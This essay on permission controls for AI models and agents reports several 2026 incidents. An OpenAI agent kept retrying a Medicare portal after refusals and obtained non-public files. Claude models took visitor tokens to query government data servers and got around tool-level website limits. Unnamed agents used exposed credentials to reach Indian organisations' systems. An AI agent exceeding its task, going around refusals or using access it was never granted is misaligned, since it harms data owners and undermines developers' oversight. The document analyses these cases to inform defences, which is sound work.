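| Method | Accuracy gap | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Activate | 0.20 | one adapter per domain |
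| Merge | 0.18 | one adapter per domain, then merging |
| Union | 0.59 | one adapter per combination of domains |

The gaps are smaller because the adapters interfered with each other and gave authorised users worse answers, not because restricted data leaked. Union avoids this, but ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues expect a real organisation to need far fewer.

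Their other test measures how well an auditor can tell from the model's behaviour which domain's adapter is on. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For users with access to one domain, scores were at least 0.93 for both models on four of the five datasets, whichever detection method the auditor used. This is good evidence that the software switched on the right adapters. *PermDoRA* (2026), a later preprint, reports an average of only 0.65 on three SimpleQA topics in a different set-up, so the high scores may depend on details of the training.

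The fifth dataset, PubMedQA, consists of questions about medical research, which Jayaraman and colleagues automatically grouped into ten domains. The accuracy gap between users with and without access to a domain was close to zero, because the other domains taught the model much the same things. Jayaraman and colleagues treat this as a result of the artificial division, which is fair, but real departments overlap too. If the cardiology and pharmacy files describe the same patients, a pharmacist's adapter may support a good guess about a patient's heart condition, even when the system switches on only the adapters the pharmacist is authorized to use.

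*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against dividing a model's weights because restricted knowledge is too entangled with general ability to separate cleanly. This is a serious problem for a model already trained on everything, but less of one for adapters that were never trained on each other's data. The paper instead proposes leaving the weights unchanged and steering the model's internal activity according to the user's permissions. The restricted knowledge then stays in the model that answers everyone, so secrecy depends on the steering working every time.

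Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't scale beyond a handful of domains or handle deep hierarchies of overlapping domains. Hospitals need much finer divisions. A SMART token can confine an app to one patient's record, but a hospital with 50,000 patients would need 50,000 adapters to do the same, and some patients' files would be too short to train on. The hospital would also have to retrain an adapter whenever that patient's record changed.

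A hospital is better off keeping individual records out of training and having software fetch them on request, with a permission check each time, as Copilot does with documents. The model then has no information about a patient until the server releases her record. But it also can't use patterns across thousands of patients, which are often the reason for training on their records.

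## An agent with no credentials: the Australian Medicare portal

A permission check on each request protects a record only if the server enforces it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, without an account, a password or a token. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Much of the public detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

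### The agent and the portal

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency that publishes health statistics. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregated data. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal.

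According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent seems to have approached the portal for routine access to statistics and kept trying after the portal refused some of its requests. Eventually the portal's public interface carried out requests it should have refused. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

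Reports date the breach to either 18 or 19 June because of the time difference. The timeline puts it at about 4 to 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June in Australian Eastern Standard Time, which was 6 to 7 p.m. on 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and 11 a.m. to noon on 18 June in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) gives the date as 18 June.

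The second of the four conditions failed here because the server did not properly check every request. The same condition failed at Asana, but Asana's users were customers with valid connections. The Medicare agent had not been granted any access, so there was no permission for its developer to narrow or withdraw.

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying the system had "not been in any way compromised". He may have meant Medicare as a whole, but a portal on which an outsider can create a file has been compromised in the ordinary sense. Marles also called the agent's dealings with three other government websites, including the Institute's, "entirely normal". That fits the outcome, since the agent got only public information there, but not its failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute.

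### Who checked what the agent had read

OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or gained lasting access. Marles also said that no individual's medical data was involved. An OpenAI spokesperson said the agent did get aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

The finding comes from the company whose agent broke in, but it still deserves some weight. Whatever the model reads has to enter its context, so a complete transcript of the run would show any patient record the server returned. The finding is also plausible because the portal exists to supply totals. But totals can identify people too. If a table shows that one person in a small town received a rare treatment, the neighbours may know who it was. The published accounts don't say whether the non-public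 files contained counts that small.

Albanese announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported at the time that the government had no evidence of access to personal information but was still investigating. In November Albanese repeated that the agent had accessed no personal information. Press reports of that announcement include no findings from the server's logs, which would be the best independent check on OpenAI's review.

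### Eighty-three days

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review it started after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to a mailbox for security reports from the public. Services Australia noticed it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the fault on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Anyone else who found the fault during this time could have used it.

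Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to learn more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He called this response "not good enough". Information Age also reports that he described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

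Services Australia's failure to notice is easy to understand, because copying a file, unlike the deletion at PocketOS, leaves the original in place and the portal working as before.

### Servers the developer does not control

Withholding a token restricts an agent only if every server it can contact enforces its own access rules. The Institute's refusal protected the Institute's data, but the agent moved on to a server with a weaker check. Similarly, the hospital's 401 error keeps the trading agent out of the hospital's server only. If a testing laboratory keeps copies of the same blood results on an old website open to anyone, the agent can read them there.

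The take-grant proof in the second section has the same limit, because it assumes that the servers enforce the permissions in the diagram. A faulty portal in effect adds arrows that no auditor would have drawn, one from every program that can contact it.

The risk grows with the number of servers an agent visits. Suppose, for illustration, that one public server in 200 has a serious fault of this kind and that the faults are independent. An agent that visits 400 servers then has a 1 − 0.995^400 ≈ 87% chance of reaching at least one faulty server, while an agent confined to ten servers has about a 5% chance. These figures are upper limits on the risk, because most agents that reach a faulty server will never send the request that exposes the fault. The ratio between them still shows why a developer might want to limit where an agent can go.

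### Outbound network restriction

An outbound network restriction limits which outside servers an agent can contact. Software between the agent's machine and the internet checks each request's destination against an approved list and blocks any request to a server that isn't on it. The restriction therefore doesn't depend on the model's obedience or the quality of the outside server. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode uses a similar limit to keep a user's data from getting out, while the purpose here is to keep the agent away from other people's systems.

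Anthropic applies the strictest version to tests of its models' hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, these tests should run by default in an isolated environment with no internet access. The only permitted connection is to the model's own API, and the API keys should stay outside the environment.

Whether a restriction would have protected the Medicare portal depends on its list. The table applies five possible rules to an agent with the same research task.

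| What the agent can contact | Can it reach the portal? | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own API | no | it can't look anything up |
| Saved copies of published statistics | no | it misses whatever nobody saved, and recent updates |
| Approved websites, without the portal | no | it loses any figures published only on the portal |
| Approved websites, with the portal | yes | it can't follow a lead to an unlisted site |
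| The whole internet | yes | none |

The fourth rule might not have blocked the agent's requests. The portal was a proper source for research on medical spending, so a careful developer could easily have approved it in June. A list of approved servers can't distinguish a normal query from one that the portal ought to refuse. The developer could also restrict the kinds of request, for example by allowing the agent to download fixed pages but not to submit queries. But the agent could then make little use of a statistics portal that builds each table on demand.

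For this task, saved copies look like the best compromise. Someone downloads the published Medicare tables once, and the agent works from those copies. This mainly restricts open-ended research, where nobody knows beforehand which sources will matter.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got around restrictions on outside websites, some of them run by government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* says the company then cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some evaluations offline and dropped others. Developers usually compare models' search skills on public benchmarks that run on the live internet, so a developer that cuts access may be unable to make that comparison. Anthropic's report announced no change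 to web access in its customer products, where the same restriction would remove much of what people pay for.

The report also shows why it matters where a limit is enforced. Several models had found ways around a limit that Anthropic had built into some of the tools they used to fetch web pages. A block in the network applies to every connection the machine makes, whichever tool the model uses.

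### A token for any visitor

One of the cases behind Anthropic's October report seems to be an incident in the US state of Georgia, where Claude did have a token, issued by the state's own server. CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say* gives the company's account. Claude was working on an internal statistics project that needed public data. It learned from an archived copy of the state agency's website that a public dashboard issued access tokens to visitors. It requested one without being told to and used it to query the dashboard.

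Claude retrieved only aggregate counts. Anthropic and the state say it did not enter the voter registration system or obtain any individual's record. Officials have not said when this happened, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (2026). Anthropic's report on what appears to be the same case names Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June.

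The accounts conflict on whether the data normally carried a fee. Anthropic's spokesperson first said it did. According to Outlook India's *Claude AI, Georgia Voter Data and the 2026 US Midterms Paywall Dispute* (2026), the state replied on 26 October that its Data Hub was free and that Anthropic had confirmed the agent bypassed no paywall. Both may be partly right. Anthropic also said the counts could be derived from voter data that Georgia sells to anyone, so the state may charge for the detailed data and publish the totals free. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Gov. Kemp reasserts confidence in voting security after AI review* notes that the state has not published which datasets Claude queried, which makes the question hard to settle from outside.

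Even the setting of the incident is uncertain. CNA's *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* quotes an earlier statement in which Anthropic said it happened "in a training run".

### What a server allows and what its owner accepts

By the state's account, Claude did nothing that Georgia forbids. A spokesperson for the Secretary of State's office said that Claude had accessed the information "just as anyone else in this country can" and that the office saw no reason to change its website. A token that every visitor receives doesn't identify who is making a request. At most, the server can use it to count or block a visitor's requests. The token is therefore weak evidence that its holder has permission, and requiring one is hardly a barrier.

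But the server's response alone doesn't show whether access was permitted. The Medicare portal also carried out the agent's requests. If that amounted to permission, the agent would have been entitled to the non-public files, which even OpenAI doesn't claim. The cases differ in what the owners had agreed to. Georgia had opened its dashboard to everyone, while Services Australia had published some data, withheld the rest and, through the portal, refused some of the agent's earlier requests.

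Anthropic's October report describes a case between these two. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took working tokens that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly for data that the public can normally get only for a fee. The government had technically made the data available, but it presumably meant the tokens only for drawing the map, so their scope was wider than intended, as at PocketOS.

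A person who wants such data usually sees a price or a set of conditions first. An agent that queries the server directly may never load the page that states them, and so has less evidence of the owner's wishes than an ordinary visitor. It also can't rely on the owner approving the access later. Georgia's officials accepted the access after investigating it, but another owner might have objected.

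An agent can stay within a data owner's rules and still exceed its user's instructions. Claude's user had asked for help with statistics and had not asked it to obtain a token. Anthropic says it has since introduced measures to block this kind of action, although the state did not object to it.

Australian law is not yet settled on what follows when an agent ignores an owner's refusal. In September Albanese said the government would seek urgent advice on whether the Medicare breach involved an offence. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which the site compiled from other reports partly with AI, says that the agent broke no current law. It also says that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't support the claim that the agent broke no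 law, since the police had not examined the question.

Computer-crime laws are also hard to apply here because they usually require intent to gain access, and OpenAI says it had none. The government has agreed to consider the review's recommendation for a separate offence of failing to prevent harm. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, relaying The Guardian, explains that this offence could apply to the developer of a model that carries out harmful actions, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. In court, the developer could cite an outbound network restriction as one such step.

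### India's warning about exposed credentials

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a "critical" advisory about more harmful cases on 15 October. AI companies had told CERT-In that their agents had gone beyond their tasks during research and evaluation and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) reports that the agents read business records containing personal data and confidential material. None of the organisations noticed the access, and each learned of it only because the AI company disclosed it.

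These agents started without credentials for the systems they entered but found some, as the PocketOS agent did. The credentials were in application settings and public code repositories, and some cloud accounts had more permissions than they should have. Agents also repeatedly recovered the same exposed credential and used it in separate operations, so a key that stays valid after one incident can lead to another.

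According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, the advisory does not identify the developers or the organisations, or give the number of records the agents read. Readers therefore can't judge how serious the cases were, or whether any overlap with incidents the companies have described elsewhere.

CERT-In advises developers and testers to block all outbound connections except those a task strictly needs, and to do so in the network rather than through instructions to the model. It also advises them to use artificial targets and test credentials, stop an agent automatically if it touches an unapproved outside system, and quickly notify the owner of any real system it reaches.

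Organisations that hold data should search their code and its history for exposed credentials, replace any they find, and shut down interfaces that are dormant or exist only for testing. CERT-In also tells them to keep logs for at least 180 days. Services Australia received OpenAI's email 83 days after the breach, and an agency that kept its logs for only 60 days would have lost the record of the breach by then.

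The advisory also covers criminals. CERT-In found that some were using freely available AI hacking tools in a financially motivated campaign against Indian targets, and had cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. These criminals will not follow advice to developers, so an organisation has only its own credentials, checks and monitoring to defend against them.

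### Australia's eighteen recommendations

The Australian government's rapid review of the Medicare breach produced 18 recommendations, and Albanese announced on 10 November that the government had accepted them all. The government had not released the full report by then, so the recommendations are known mainly from the announcement and press coverage.

UA.News lists six duties that the government will consider for AI developers:

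- keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- report incidents to the government promptly
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish their safety frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules

A new regulator will oversee security controls and be able to impose significant penalties, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Accepting the recommendations doesn't yet bind developers, because the government plans to introduce the legislation next year. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, but the length of the reporting period was still unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

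According to the same account, the recommendations for government agencies include clearer rules for reporting and escalating vulnerabilities and incidents, better procedures for responding to them, and more training in AI and cybersecurity. Agencies would also expose fewer systems by shutting down or separating any that don't need an internet connection.

A reporting duty would have shortened the 83 days, but it would not have kept the agent out. The duty to maintain safety controls might have kept it out, if the regulator interpreted that duty to include a restricted network. A rule against unnecessary connections at agencies might not have taken the statistics portal offline, because researchers use it. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, has asked for the data to be moved from the portal, which is an old system, to data.gov.au, the government's better-protected site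 for open data. The non-public files should not be moved there, because an open data site does not need to hold them.

Developers' duties also apply only to companies that Australia can regulate. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, since other people might use agents to do deliberately what OpenAI's had done by accident. The advice is sound, because the next program to find such a fault may belong to someone who does not report it. It also suits OpenAI, because it moves part of the work to the agencies.
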